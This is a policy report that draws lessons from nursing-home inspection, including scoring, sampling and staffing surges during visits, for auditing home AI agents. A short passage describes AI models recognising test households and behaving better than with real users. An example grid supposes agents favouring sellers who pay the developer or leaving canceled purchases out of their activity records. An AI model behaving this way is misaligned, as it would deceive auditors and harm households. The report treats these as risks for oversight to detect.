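# Lessons from long-term care inspection for auditing AI agents in homes

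## What care inspectors and auditors of home AI agents need to find out

Long-term care is help with washing, dressing, eating, taking medicines and nursing for people who can't manage daily life alone because of age, illness or disability. Some get it in nursing homes, others from carers who come to the house. In most rich countries a public regulator checks its quality. The regulator's main difficulty is that the care happens in private, in bedrooms and bathrooms. Inspectors who spend four days a year in a nursing home see about 1 percent of its days, and probably a smaller share of its nights. The residents see much more, but many have dementia or fear the consequences of complaining. The staff know what happens on an ordinary night, but they may have reasons not to tell inspectors.

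Home AI agents now pose a similar difficulty. A home AI agent is software or a robot that acts on its own for people in a household, through their accounts, their devices or a robot body. It may dispute a bill, order groceries or fold towels while nobody watches, and the developer (the company that builds or runs it) often holds the best records of what it did. An outsider who wants to know whether such agents treat people well would naturally turn to a third-party audit, which is an examination against stated criteria by an organization that neither built nor sells the product. The auditor would then be in roughly the same position as the care inspector. In both cases, someone depends on a service they receive in private, and the provider knows more about that service than the overseer, who sees only a small part of it.

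Care inspectors and auditors of home AI agents both want to know what happens on ordinary days, but they have to infer it from visits, tests and records that may not be typical. Care regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how such inferences go wrong, mostly in the United States, where the data are richest.

### Who runs, pays for and inspects nursing homes

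For-profit companies own most of the roughly 15,000 nursing homes in the United States, and nonprofits and local governments run the rest. The standard economic argument for regulating companies that run care services, usually called "operators", is that buyers have trouble finding out how good the care is, monitoring it and acting on what they learn. The National Academies' *The National Imperative to Improve Nursing Home Quality* (2022) repeats this argument.

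Most of the money is public. Medicare, the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays for short stays after hospitalization. Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes, pays much of the cost of long-term stays. The federal government's formal role in overseeing the homes began with these two programs in 1965. The present system dates mostly from a 1987 law. Congress passed it soon after the Institute of Medicine, the National Academies' health arm, reported that care in many government-certified homes was very inadequate and "sometimes shockingly deficient".

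Payment is also the regulator's main means of control. States license nursing homes, but they consider refusing or revoking a license drastic and have excluded few homes that way. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that also publishes nursing home ratings, sets the stricter standards that homes must meet to bill Medicare and Medicaid. State agencies send inspection teams, which must include a registered nurse and follow a federal protocol. The state then reports its findings and recommends penalties, and CMS can overrule it.

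The two programs need enough homes to stay open for their beneficiaries, so they cannot demand much more than the minimum without paying more, and the National Academies call the federal requirements "rather modest". The survey budget stayed at about $397 million a year from fiscal 2014 until at least 2022, while states struggled to hire inspectors at the salaries they could offer. Public programs lack even this limited influence over most home AI agents, because households pay for them directly or get them free. But when a public agency buys the devices, such as the companion robots that New York State gives to some older residents, it could make an audit a condition of payment.

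CMS, and a family choosing a home, can draw on five kinds of information:

- Inspectors make an unannounced visit, officially a "survey", to every home about once a year and at least every 15 months (the standard inspection), and they write up each breach of a care standard as a deficiency, which they grade by its severity and by how widespread it is.
- Homes send CMS the hours their staff worked each day, which they must take from payroll and which CMS can audit; this is the Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ).
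- Staff at the home complete a clinical assessment of each resident, the Minimum Data Set (MDS), and CMS uses it to compute quality measures, which are published rates such as the share of residents who had a fall with major injury.
- CMS turns inspections, staffing and quality measures into a star rating, a score from one to five.
- Residents, relatives and others complain to the state, which must investigate the gravest complaints within days.

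Much of the data on a nursing home comes from its operator. The home supplies the payroll hours and fills in the assessments, so any errors in them carry into the star rating. Inspection visits and complaints provide information from other sources, as do claims data, the bills that hospitals and other providers send to insurers. If a resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital sends a bill whether or not the nursing home recorded a fall. Some quality measures use claims data for that reason. CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, the agency's page for the public, warns families that no rating can cover everything that matters to a particular person and advises them to visit.

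Visits also have a weakness in their timing. The inspection hazard is the chance that an inspection comes in the next period, given that it has not come yet. With a limit of 15 months between inspections, this hazard must rise as the months pass, and a nursing home's manager can work that out.

Since 2009, England's Care Quality Commission has registered and inspected care homes, hospitals, doctors' practices and the agencies that send carers into private houses. Operating without registration is an offense, so the commission enforces standards by controlling permission to operate rather than payment. It grades services on a four-point scale from outstanding to inadequate. Australia's Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, which began work in 2019, registers operators, audits them against national standards and handles complaints. The federal health department publishes star ratings for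 residential homes, based partly on interviews with residents.

Home care is the closer parallel to an AI agent in the home, and inspectors see even less of it. They typically visit the agency's office, read files and telephone clients. They can watch care being given only if a client lets them in.

### AI agents in homes at the end of 2026

Personal agents that work through a user's accounts are the newest kind and already the most consequential. Meta released one, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. The National Academies' complaint rates for 2018 imply about 1.4 million US nursing home residents,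 so Muse reached roughly seven times that many people in six weeks.

Accounts overstate use, though. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which relied on internal data from the weeks after launch, reported that a little over 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one prompt, while more than 4 million used it in some way. About a million people a week were apparently getting something from the agent without asking it for anything, perhaps by reading its suggestions, and an auditor who sampled conversations would miss them.

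Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate for the user and keep working unsupervised after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and can allow it, block it or refer it to the user. Once the user has authorized a lower-risk task, Muse can proceed without asking again. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta chose this design because its executives knew that people who must approve every small thing start approving by reflex. The design is sensible, but auditors still need to find out how carefully people read the requests they do get, since an approval given in half a second is weak evidence that anyone supervised the purchase.

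Muse also shows users a full trail of what it has done and plans to do. This activity record, a log of what a home AI agent did, such as the tools it called, the messages it sent and the purchases it made, is probably the closest thing an auditor has to a nursing home's charts. Meta announced a version of Muse for later in 2026 that encrypts the agent's whole machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta itself cannot read the contents. That protects privacy, but an auditor could no longer get the record from the developer and would have to ask each household.

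Auditors also need to check whether an agent favors sellers who pay the company that runs it. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A household has almost no way to tell from its own purchases whether the agent favors those businesses, but someone who could compare many thousands of purchases might be able to.

OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, appeared in September 2026 for subscribers on a $100-a-month plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company extended it on December 2 to the $20 plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A dot can browse, send email and buy things, depending on the accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday household examples. A dot catches an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better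 deal, or sees that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

Forlini adds that in November OpenAI began routing tasks to different underlying models to save computing power, and released two more models. An auditor who tested a dot in October therefore tested a model that many users' tasks may no longer run on. Such a change can affect many homes at once, whereas staff turnover in nursing homes is high but happens at different times in different buildings.

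Household voice and device assistants are older, but Amazon and Google both began moving theirs to large language models in 2025, as Alexa+ and Gemini for Home. These assistants switch lights, adjust heating and run routines that someone may have forgotten setting up, and Alexa+ can also order groceries or book a repair. They respond to whoever is in the room, including children, guests and paid carers who never consented. An auditor who asked only the account holder about the device would leave these people out.

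Care and companion devices do less, and their users are closer to needing a nursing home. ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, gives reminders about medicines and can keep a relative informed. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to older residents in 2022. Few of these devices' actions show up in a bank statement. Inspectors and auditors need to find out whether the reminder came, whether it was right, and what happened when the user ignored it.

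Most home robots are still on order or in trials. 1X offers its humanoid NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Chip). It has started production in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026 (heise online, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). In July, Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders for an $8,000 machine that folds laundry (Morgan, 2026, *Forget the LG CLOiD*). A San Francisco company offers house cleaning by humanoid robot (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027, and the hands are still a problem (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

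The best measure of what such robots can do alone comes from a developer. Figure, a California company, tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not encountered before, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56 percent, compared with 9 percent for a model that Figure trained without its data on human behavior. The remaining 44 percent of trials were unfinished, and the success rate does not separate harmless failures, such as a half-folded towel, from dangerous ones, such as a robot falling on someone.

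Mielnik notes that NEO will not work fully on its own at first and that people will control it remotely. An auditor would need to know whether the software or a person chose each action, because a month without problems under human control is weak evidence that the software works well.

### What AI audits and product standards cover now

Outside auditing of AI exists, but it is limited and looks mainly at companies and their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent auditing of the most capable AI developers, reports that most third-party assessments use only public information and publicly accessible products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.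 The paper ranks audits on four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

In principle, this work covers behavior inside homes, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for unintended behavior that harms users or their property. But they would have auditors examine the developer's digital systems, hardware and governance. Nobody seems to have published a third-party audit that measures what a home AI agent does across a sample of ordinary households. An outsider can buy a subscription, invent a household and see what the agent does with it. This is worth doing, but an AI model may treat the situation as a likely test, which this report calls test recognition and much of the literature calls evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it does so, the invented household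 will get better service than real ones.

Robots and connected devices are also covered by product standards, which are older and more concrete. The international standard ISO 13482, first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including machines that fetch things, support a person's movement or carry a person. Most of it deals with physical hazards such as collisions and loss of balance, but it also addresses wrong decisions by the robot. UL 3300 covers consumer and service robots in North America. A European standard, EN 303 645, sets basic security rules for connected consumer devices, such as a ban on shipping every unit with the same default password. A laboratory can test a sample product against any of these standards before the product goes on sale, but it does not check six months later how a robot behaves around a particular man with dementia. An agent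 like Muse, which runs on a rented computer in the cloud, has no body for the laboratory to test.

An auditor of home agents therefore has much less to work with than a care inspector. The auditor has no right to visit, and the agents' activity records belong to the developer or the household. Developers publish their own success rates from tests such as Figure's trials and LifeVal, which OpenAI uses to score its agents on chores like ordering groceries and booking classes. No public body rates the agents' conduct in homes, and a person may complain to the developer, the shop or the bank, none of which has to tell the others.

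## How an inspection visit becomes a score

Inspectors make most of the judgments in a standard inspection before the score is calculated. They decide which residents to look at closely and how serious each problem is, and a fixed formula then turns those decisions into a score.

### From the entrance meeting to the plan of correction

Under CMS's *Long Term Care Survey Process (LTCSP) Procedure Guide* (2026), the team starts work up to five business days before the visit. One inspector, the coordinator, reads the home's earlier deficiencies, the complaints since the last inspection and the payroll staffing report. The coordinator also contacts the ombudsman, an independent advocate for residents. Software uses recent MDS assessments to pick some of the residents the team must see.

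On arrival, the coordinator meets the administrator and asks for documents. The other inspectors go straight to the units they will cover, and one of them briefly visits the kitchen. If the payroll data show days with too little registered nurse cover, the coordinator names the dates and warns that a deficiency will follow unless the home produces acceptable evidence, so a home can lose points before inspectors have observed any nursing.

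Inspectors next go from room to room without staff. They screen every resident, often with only a look from head to toe, and each inspector selects about eight for observation, an interview and a short review of records. The screening takes most of the first eight to ten hours. In an example from CMS, a home had recorded that a woman developed a heel sore in its care. She tells the inspector that new shoes caused the sore and that it has healed, so the inspector doesn't select her. The decision is reasonable, but it depends on her memory and her willingness to talk. Inspectors don't have to write down why they passed over a resident, so nobody can check that choice later.

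For a home with 100 residents, CMS recommends four inspectors. They start with a pool of about 32 people and cut it to a sample of 20 at a meeting that takes about an hour. CMS recommends two inspectors for the smallest homes and five for the largest. The team normally samples anyone who may have suffered harm or abuse, along with people named in open complaints, up to a limit. It also reads the files of up to three former residents, ideally one who died, one who went to the hospital and one who moved out.

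This sample deliberately over-represents residents who are likely to have problems, so it helps inspectors find problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are. If 5 of the 20 sampled residents received poor care, it doesn't follow that a quarter of all the home's residents did. To estimate a failure rate as well as find failures, an auditor of home AI agents will need a random sample of households in addition to a targeted one.

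For the rest of the visit, inspectors watch the sampled residents receive care, talk to them and to staff and relatives, and compare the records with what they saw and heard. They also check meals, infection control and the handling of medicines across the home, and interview the residents' council. At the end, the team decides together which breaches to cite and how to grade them. It describes its preliminary findings to the managers at an exit meeting but withholds the grades unless it has found immediate jeopardy, CMS's term for a breach that has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death.

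Inspectors spend an average of 4.9 days on site, according to *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026). They can cite more than 200 kinds of violation and write up an average of 5.5 deficiencies per inspection. Between 2013 and 2019, they found at least one deficiency in about 84 percent of inspections.

The home receives a written statement of deficiencies and must answer with a plan of correction, which sets out how it will fix each one and by when. Inspectors usually return within 12 weeks to check. Under rules that CMS revised in March 2026, they can verify some corrections from documents without returning (Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services, *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7*). A home that hasn't fixed everything within six months risks losing its Medicare and Medicaid contracts.

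### Points for severity and scope

Each deficiency gets a letter from A to L for its severity and its scope. "Isolated" means that it affected one resident or very few, "pattern" that it affected more than a few, and "widespread" that it ran through the home or could affect most of the people in it. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) gives the points for each letter:

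| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy to health or safety | J: 50 (75) | K: 100 (125) | L: 150 (175) |
| Actual harm, but no immediate jeopardy | G: 20 | H: 35 (40) | I: 45 (50) |
| No actual harm, but potential for more than minimal harm | D: 4 | E: 8 | F: 16 (20) |
| No actual harm, potential for minimal harm | A: 0 | B: 0 | C: 0 |

The higher figures in parentheses apply to breaches of certain core requirements, such as those on abuse or quality of care. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care operators, describes the July 2026 update of CMS's guide as a change to the thresholds for quality measures, so the points for deficiencies probably haven't changed.

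Until July 2025 CMS averaged three inspection cycles, but the pandemic and a flat budget had left some of the oldest inspections more than 45 months out of date. Since then, as CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains, the latest cycle has had a weight of 75 percent and the one before it 25 percent. Deficiencies from complaint investigations count at 75 percent if they are less than a year old and at 25 percent if they are from the two years before that.

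Suppose that inspectors cite a home for three D-level deficiencies and one G in the latest cycle, and one E in the earlier cycle. The latest cycle comes to 3 × 4 + 20 = 32 points and the earlier one to 8. The home's health inspection score is

0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 8 = 26,

and lower is better. If the home fails to correct its deficiencies by the first revisit and needs a second, CMS adds half of that cycle's points, so 32 becomes 48 and the score rises to 38. A third revisit raises the addition to 70 percent and a fourth to 85 percent.

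CMS chose these ratios rather than measuring them. Thirteen isolated lapses that harmed nobody add up to 52 points, while putting one resident in immediate jeopardy adds 50, so the first home scores worse, though few families would rank the two that way. The score also depends on how the inspection team divides up its evidence. When one breach has harmed a single resident and put many others at some risk, inspectors must grade it by the worst case, as isolated actual harm. The breach then scores 20 points, with nothing added for the risk to the other residents.

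If a home put residents in immediate jeopardy but had already corrected the breach when inspectors arrived, CMS assigns 20 points instead of the usual 50 to 150. The failure still counts against the operator, but finding and fixing it early reduces the penalty. A developer should get similar credit from an auditor if it discovers that its agent has been paying bills twice, fixes the fault and can prove the fix. Without that credit, it will have less reason to look for faults.

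CMS compares a home's health inspection score only with those of other homes in the same state. The best 10 percent get five stars, the worst 20 percent get one, and the rest are split equally among two, three and four. Under the August 2026 thresholds in CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), a score of 26 earns five stars in California, three in Iowa and two in Alabama.

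### What inspectors can see in five days

Five days are about 1.4 percent of a year. If something happens on *k* random days a year, the chance that at least one of them falls within a five-day visit is about

1 − (1 − 5/365)^*k*.

This gives about 15 percent for something that happens on 12 days a year, such as a night when one aide looks after a whole floor, and about 51 percent for something that happens once a week. Both figures are upper limits, because inspectors mostly work by day, can't be in every room, and are watching staff who know they are there. Homes also change their behavior as the next visit approaches, which is a separate problem.

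Inspectors are much more likely to catch an event that leaves a trace. If a bruise stays visible for two weeks, the period in which they could catch its cause grows from 5 days to 19, and their chance of catching at least one of 12 such events rises to about 47 percent. A note in a chart lasts all year, but it helps only if someone wrote it truthfully and an inspector reads it. Inspectors are therefore much better at finding pressure sores and weight loss than at finding rough handling or an unanswered call bell. The same applies to auditing AI agents in homes. A wrong purchase stays on a bank statement for years, while a curt answer to a confused man at 3 a.m. may leave no trace unless the activity record includes it.

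Small samples add further errors. To check medicines, inspectors watch staff give at least about 25 doses, and they cite the home if the error rate reaches 5 percent. In 25 doses, one error is 4 percent and two are 8 percent, so the home passes with one error and fails with two. A home whose true error rate is 10 percent will pass about 27 percent of the time, and a home with a true rate of 3 percent will fail about 17 percent of the time. Even careful inspectors can reduce these errors only by watching more doses. An auditor who gives an agent 25 shopping tasks and applies the same 5 percent threshold faces the same odds.

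CMS has nevertheless begun to shorten some visits. On September 8, 2026, states started using a "risk-based" inspection for homes with good records, which CMS (2026) estimates are about 12 percent of all homes. It takes roughly half the time on site and, according to *Responding to Questions About CMS’s Risk-Based Surveys* (2026) by LTCCC, an advocacy group for residents, about a third as many inspectors. LTCCC objects that infection control is the only home-wide check inspectors must still make. They look at the kitchen, nurse staffing or how staff give medicines only if something raises a concern. Halving the visit also cuts its chance of falling on one of those 12 bad nights from about 15 percent to 8.

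The argument for shorter visits is that inspectors are scarce. Their complaint work has grown by more than 20 percent since 2015 on a flat budget, and hours saved at good homes can be used to inspect bad ones. PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care clinicians, notes that CMS also tested the method in 22 states from 2023 and reported findings comparable to those of full inspections. But that test covered only a little over 100 homes. If a full inspection would find a serious problem in, say, 5 percent of such homes, about five of every 100 would have one, and a method that missed two of them would be hard to tell from one that missed none.

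The choice of homes matters more than the length of the visit, because a short inspection of a safe home does little harm. To qualify for the shorter inspection, a home needs, among other things, five stars overall, at least three for staffing, and no citation for actual harm or worse in its last cycle. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal ‘gold trophy’ status* that ten Iowa homes eligible for the shorter inspection had citations for abuse in 2025 or 2026. An abuse citation below the level of actual harm doesn't disqualify a home. If a complaint investigation confirms abuse after the home has qualified, the state must go back to the full inspection, but families may still see the trophy icon on CMS's website for a while. LTCCC adds that CMS tells inspectors on these shorter visits not to review the home's history of abuse, which coordinators of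 full inspections must look up. That seems a mistake, since reading the history takes minutes and is one of the few ways to learn about days when no inspector was there.

### Whether a second team would find the same things

Federal inspectors check a 5 percent sample of the states' inspections. They either accompany the state team or inspect the home again within 60 days and compare the results. Repeating the inspection is the better test, because state inspectors probably work more carefully when a federal inspector is with them.

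The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, analyzed the repeat inspections of fiscal 2002 to 2007 in *Federal Monitoring Surveys Demonstrate Continued Understatement of Serious Care Problems* (2008). Federal inspectors found that the state team had missed at least one deficiency involving actual harm or immediate jeopardy in about 15 percent of these inspections, and at least one with the potential for more than minimal harm in about 70 percent. Nine states missed serious deficiencies in a quarter or more of their repeated inspections, while seven missed none.

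Not every difference was a state error, because a home can change in 60 days and a federal inspector can also be wrong. But in most of the mismatches, the state inspectors were more lenient than the federal ones. The figures are almost twenty years old, and CMS introduced a new inspection protocol in 2017, partly to make teams more consistent. The figures are therefore good evidence that a single inspection can miss serious harm, but they don't show how often that happens today. The National Academies wrote in 2022 that recent investigations by journalists and government bodies had documented substantial lapses in oversight in several states.

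More recent data show how much results vary between states. A New Hampshire home gets one star for health inspections if it scores above 34 points, while an Illinois home gets one star only above 218. *Nursing Home Inspect*, a ProPublica database (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017), shows that as of August 2026 inspectors had found immediate jeopardy within three years in 63 percent of Texas homes and in 44 percent of those in Kansas and Minnesota, which were still among the eight highest states. It also shows that 86 percent of homes in Alabama and 56 percent in Virginia had gone two years or more without a standard inspection. For most Alabama homes, then, the "latest cycle" that carries three-quarters of the weight is based on a visit at least two years old.

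Some of this variation is real and some comes from the inspectors. CMS grades homes against others in the same state so that strict inspectors don't lower the rating of every home they visit. But this means the star ratings don't show when one state's homes really are worse. Federal teams that inspected a random sample of homes in every state could separate the two explanations, but a 5 percent sample is small for that purpose. In a state with 200 homes, it gives about ten checks a year. If the state's inspectors missed serious harm in 15 percent of their visits, ten repeat inspections would find no missed harm about one time in five.

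CMS also leaves the deficiencies that federal inspectors find in these repeat inspections off its website and out of the ratings. A family can therefore see a good score for a home where a federal team has since found harm that the state team missed.

### England's ratings and the Dash review

England's Care Quality Commission rates how safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led a service is, each on a four-point scale, and combines the five ratings into an overall one. For years inspectors chose ratings by comparing their evidence with written descriptions of each grade. They could treat one grave failure as more important than a dozen trivial ones, which CMS's addition can't do, but their ratings were harder for an outsider to reconstruct.

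In late 2023 the commission began using a "single assessment framework", under which inspectors scored services from 1 to 4 on up to 34 statements about quality and the commission converted the totals into ratings. Penny Dash, a doctor and health service chair whom the government asked to examine the commission, found in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024) that operators couldn't tell how the commission had arrived at their ratings. It sometimes combined new scores on a few statements with results from inspections several years earlier, and presented the mixture as a current rating. It had carried out about 7,000 inspections in 2023–24, down from about 16,000 in 2019–20, and roughly one in five of the places it could inspect had never had a rating. Dash also found that the commission had lost much of its expertise in particular sectors when it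 reorganized, so some inspectors visited kinds of service they didn't know well.

In October 2025 the commission proposed to undo much of this. It would write a separate framework for each sector, bring back descriptions of what each rating looks like, and let inspectors judge the five questions directly without scoring every statement under them.

England's experience suggests that numbers alone don't make a rating transparent. CMS's score is crude, but anyone with the list of deficiencies can recompute it, and the date of each inspection is public. The English scores were finer but harder to follow, largely because they combined old and new evidence in one total. Mixing old and new evidence is an even bigger problem with AI agents, because a developer can replace the underlying model in an afternoon. An auditor should record the date and software version of every finding, and shouldn't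 use results from one version to support the rating of the next.

### A grid for failures of home AI agents

The severity-by-scope grid would work fairly well for home AI agents if it covered harm to savings and privacy as well as health. Its lowest row adds no points to the score and can be dropped.

| Severity | Isolated: one household's unusual circumstances | Pattern: households that share some feature | Widespread: any household on that version |
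|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger to life, health or savings | A device misreads a daughter's note and tells one man to take his blood thinner twice. | A robot doesn't stop for people who use walking frames. | After an update, an agent no longer passes on calls for help at night. |
| Actual harm | An agent cancels one woman's meal deliveries by mistake, and she goes a day without food. | An agent renews unwanted subscriptions for users who can't read its approval screen. | An agent picks dearer goods from sellers who pay its developer. |
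| No harm yet, but potential for more than minimal harm | An agent emails one user's test results to a stranger, who deletes them unread. | A voice assistant takes orders from visiting children in homes without voice profiles. | An agent leaves purchases it later canceled out of its activity record. |

Scope needs a different definition for agents, though. Care inspectors count the residents a breach affected and enlarge the sample if they have seen too few to decide. That works because one night aide's carelessness on one floor is weak evidence about the day shift. Copies of an agent all run the same software, so a failure in one household may occur in a million others once they meet the same conditions. An auditor who sees the doubled blood thinner should try the note again with other drugs, other wording and other relatives before calling the failure isolated. If the agent goes wrong whenever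 two people edit one medication list, the scope is every household where two people edit the list.

Audits of home agents shouldn't use CMS's points. CMS gives widespread deficiencies two to four times as many points as isolated ones, which is tolerable in a building with 100 residents. When an agent has millions of users, that ratio barely reflects the difference between a failure in one household and a failure in all of them. It would be better to publish each failure's letter with an estimate of how many households it could reach, and no total score. A total would also let a developer offset a dangerous fault with a clean record on trivial ones.

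Auditors can still disagree when they grade by letter, and their clients or readers can't tell a lenient grade from a good product, so a second auditor should repeat a random sample of audits without seeing the first results. The best argument for this is the federal repeats of state inspections, which revealed that state teams were missing serious harm in about one visit in seven. The weaknesses of the federal repeats can easily be avoided. The second auditor's findings should appear next to the first's and change the grade where they are right, and the sample should be large enough to judge each auditor separately. If an auditor misses serious failures 15 percent of the time, the chance of finding no misses is about 20 percent with 10 repeats and well under 1 percent with 40.

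Repeating an inspection should cost less and reveal more with software than with nursing homes. An inspector can't recreate the conditions of an earlier nursing home visit, but two auditors can give the same version of an agent the same invented household and the same task. Because the agent may respond differently each time, each auditor should run the task many times. If their failure rates then differ by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the auditors' setup or grading, and they can compare records line by line to see which. This only works if the developer keeps the audited version available until the second auditor has finished, so the audit contract should require it.

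## How behaviour changes when an inspection is near

The five days of an inspection are unlike the rest of a nursing home's year, so even inspectors who noticed everything would misjudge the home. Nursing homes add staff while inspectors are in the building and drop back as soon as they leave. They also let staffing slip while no inspection is likely and build it up again as the next one comes due. The short surge distorts what inspectors see, and the slow cycle changes the care that residents get between visits. A surprise date can reduce the cycle but not the surge. AI models show something like the surge, though they can react to a test's content as well as its timing.

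### The surge during the visit

*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) measured the surge around inspections at more than 15,000 US nursing homes. They took daily staff hours from payroll data for 2017 to 2019, and admissions and discharges from resident assessments for 2014 to 2019. For each inspection, they looked at the 100 days on either side of its last day and treated days more than 30 days away as normal. They also adjusted for each home's usual level in each year, in each month and on each day of the week, so a home that is always short of staff on Sundays or in August doesn't distort the result. Inspections are spread almost evenly over the year, so it is hard to think of anything else that would change on exactly those days.

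The effect peaked on the day before the inspection ended. Nurses worked 10.2 more hours than usual that day (8 percent), and nurse aides worked 6.6 more (3.4 percent). Staff of all kinds, from dietitians to administrators, worked 23.6 more hours in total, equal to about three extra people on eight-hour shifts, or a fifth of the normal gap between weekdays and weekends. The homes' own employees worked almost all of the extra nursing hours, apparently by taking additional shifts.

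Homes also had fewer people to look after. Admissions fell by 9 percent on the peak day. Temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns to a nursing home within two weeks, rose by 4.3 percent. Nearly all the residents behind this increase went to a hospital and came back to the same home. A typical home has only 0.23 temporary discharges a day, so the rise amounts to about one extra discharge for every 100 homes at the peak. But unnecessary hospital stays harm frail people, and inspections seem to cause some of them. The sickest residents didn't account for most of the rise, as they should have if homes had merely been correcting a habit of not sending sick residents to hospital.

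The day after the inspection, staff hours fell to their usual level or slightly below it, and admissions and temporary discharges returned to normal. Vaccination rates, which had also risen, fell more slowly because they drop only as new residents replace vaccinated ones.

Some of this change in behaviour is innocent. Inspectors need staff to show them around, find charts and answer questions, which leaves less time for residents unless the home brings in more people. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that homes call in extra staff partly for this reason. But this doesn't explain the vaccinations, or why staffing rose more at for-profit homes, homes with poor earlier ratings and homes in areas with more competition, which have more to gain from a good result.

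Newspapers have reported that homes often know when inspectors are coming. Chen and Dillender couldn't test this well because only the end dates of inspections are reliable in the public data, so a rise in staffing five days before the end could fall before the visit or during it. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a Freedom of Information Act request and found that staffing rises on the day inspectors arrive, not before. They also found that homes get slightly more deficiencies when inspectors come sooner than usual, which would be odd if managers knew the date. Some homes may still get tip-offs, but too few to show up in the national average. The federal ban on advance notice therefore seems to work, but it doesn't stop homes from adding staff once inspectors arrive.

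### Why the ratings still predict deaths

If all homes improved by the same amount for the visit, inspectors would overrate every home but still rank them correctly, whereas the ranking could become useless if the worst homes improved most. Chen and Dillender checked whether inspection scores still reflected real differences between homes by testing whether residents of homes with better scores were less likely to die.

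A simple comparison of death rates would mislead, because healthier people may end up in better homes. Chen and Dillender therefore used distance, since people tend to choose a nearby home. Someone who lives two miles from a well-rated home and ten miles from a badly rated one is more likely to enter the well-rated one, for reasons that have little to do with health. For 5.6 million cases, they calculated how much farther the patient lived from the nearest home with an above-median score for its state than from the nearest home below the median. They then compared patients admitted in the same year from the same county. Patients' actual death rate varied with this difference in distance, even though their predicted risk of death, based on age, illnesses and other facts known in advance, hardly did.

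For patients whose choice of home depended on distance, going to a well-rated home lowered the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average death rate. The gap lasted at least a year, so the better homes did more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

This is good evidence that inspections measure something real, but it is an average over thousands of homes and doesn't help much in choosing between two of them. The ratings explain only about 10 percent of the variation in how homes affect their patients' survival. Among the quarter of homes with the largest staffing surges, the advantage of a good rating was smaller and could have been due to chance, which fits the idea that large surges make the ranking less accurate. Chen and Dillender also cite an earlier study by Olenski and Sacher, which found almost no relation between survival and the stars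 that CMS gives for inspections, which are the ratings families see. Those stars include complaint investigations, which vary in scope from home to home, and this may explain the difference, as Chen and Dillender suggest.

Inspectors can say with some confidence that one group of care homes is safer than another. They have much weaker grounds for saying that a particular home meets the legal minimum, because the minimum applies to ordinary days and the home was performing better than usual when they visited. Similarly, an auditor who certifies that a home AI agent mishandles fewer than one purchase in 10,000 is making a claim about its ordinary behaviour, and ranking agents correctly wouldn't support that claim.

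### Which citations lead to lasting improvement

Inspections might still be worthwhile if homes fixed what inspectors found. Chen and Dillender studied 14 kinds of deficiency for which national data show whether a home later improved. They compared homes that inspectors cited between 2017 and 2019 with homes that were not cited for the same kind of deficiency from 2015 to 2021.

Citations improved compliance with some rules but not others. Federal rules require a registered nurse on duty for at least eight hours a day. A citation for breaking that rule raised compliance by more than five percentage points, which cut violations by over 40 percent. The effect lasted at least two years. Homes also improved after citations for lacking a qualified social worker, for weak vaccination policies and for late assessments. But when inspectors cited a home for not having "enough nurses", its nurse hours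 didn't rise. Citations for the unnecessary use of physical restraints or sedating drugs had no visible effect on the use of either.

Chen and Dillender noticed that the citations that led to improvement tended to involve precise rules or large penalties. A rule that requires a nurse on duty for eight hours leaves less room for dispute than one that requires "enough" of something. The rule on pressure sores is fairly vague, but breaches tend to get severe grades, which bring larger fines, and sores did seem to decline after a citation. This explanation is plausible, but the 14 kinds of citation differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't settle it. A home that fixed one problem usually got no better at the others, and nearby homes didn't improve either.

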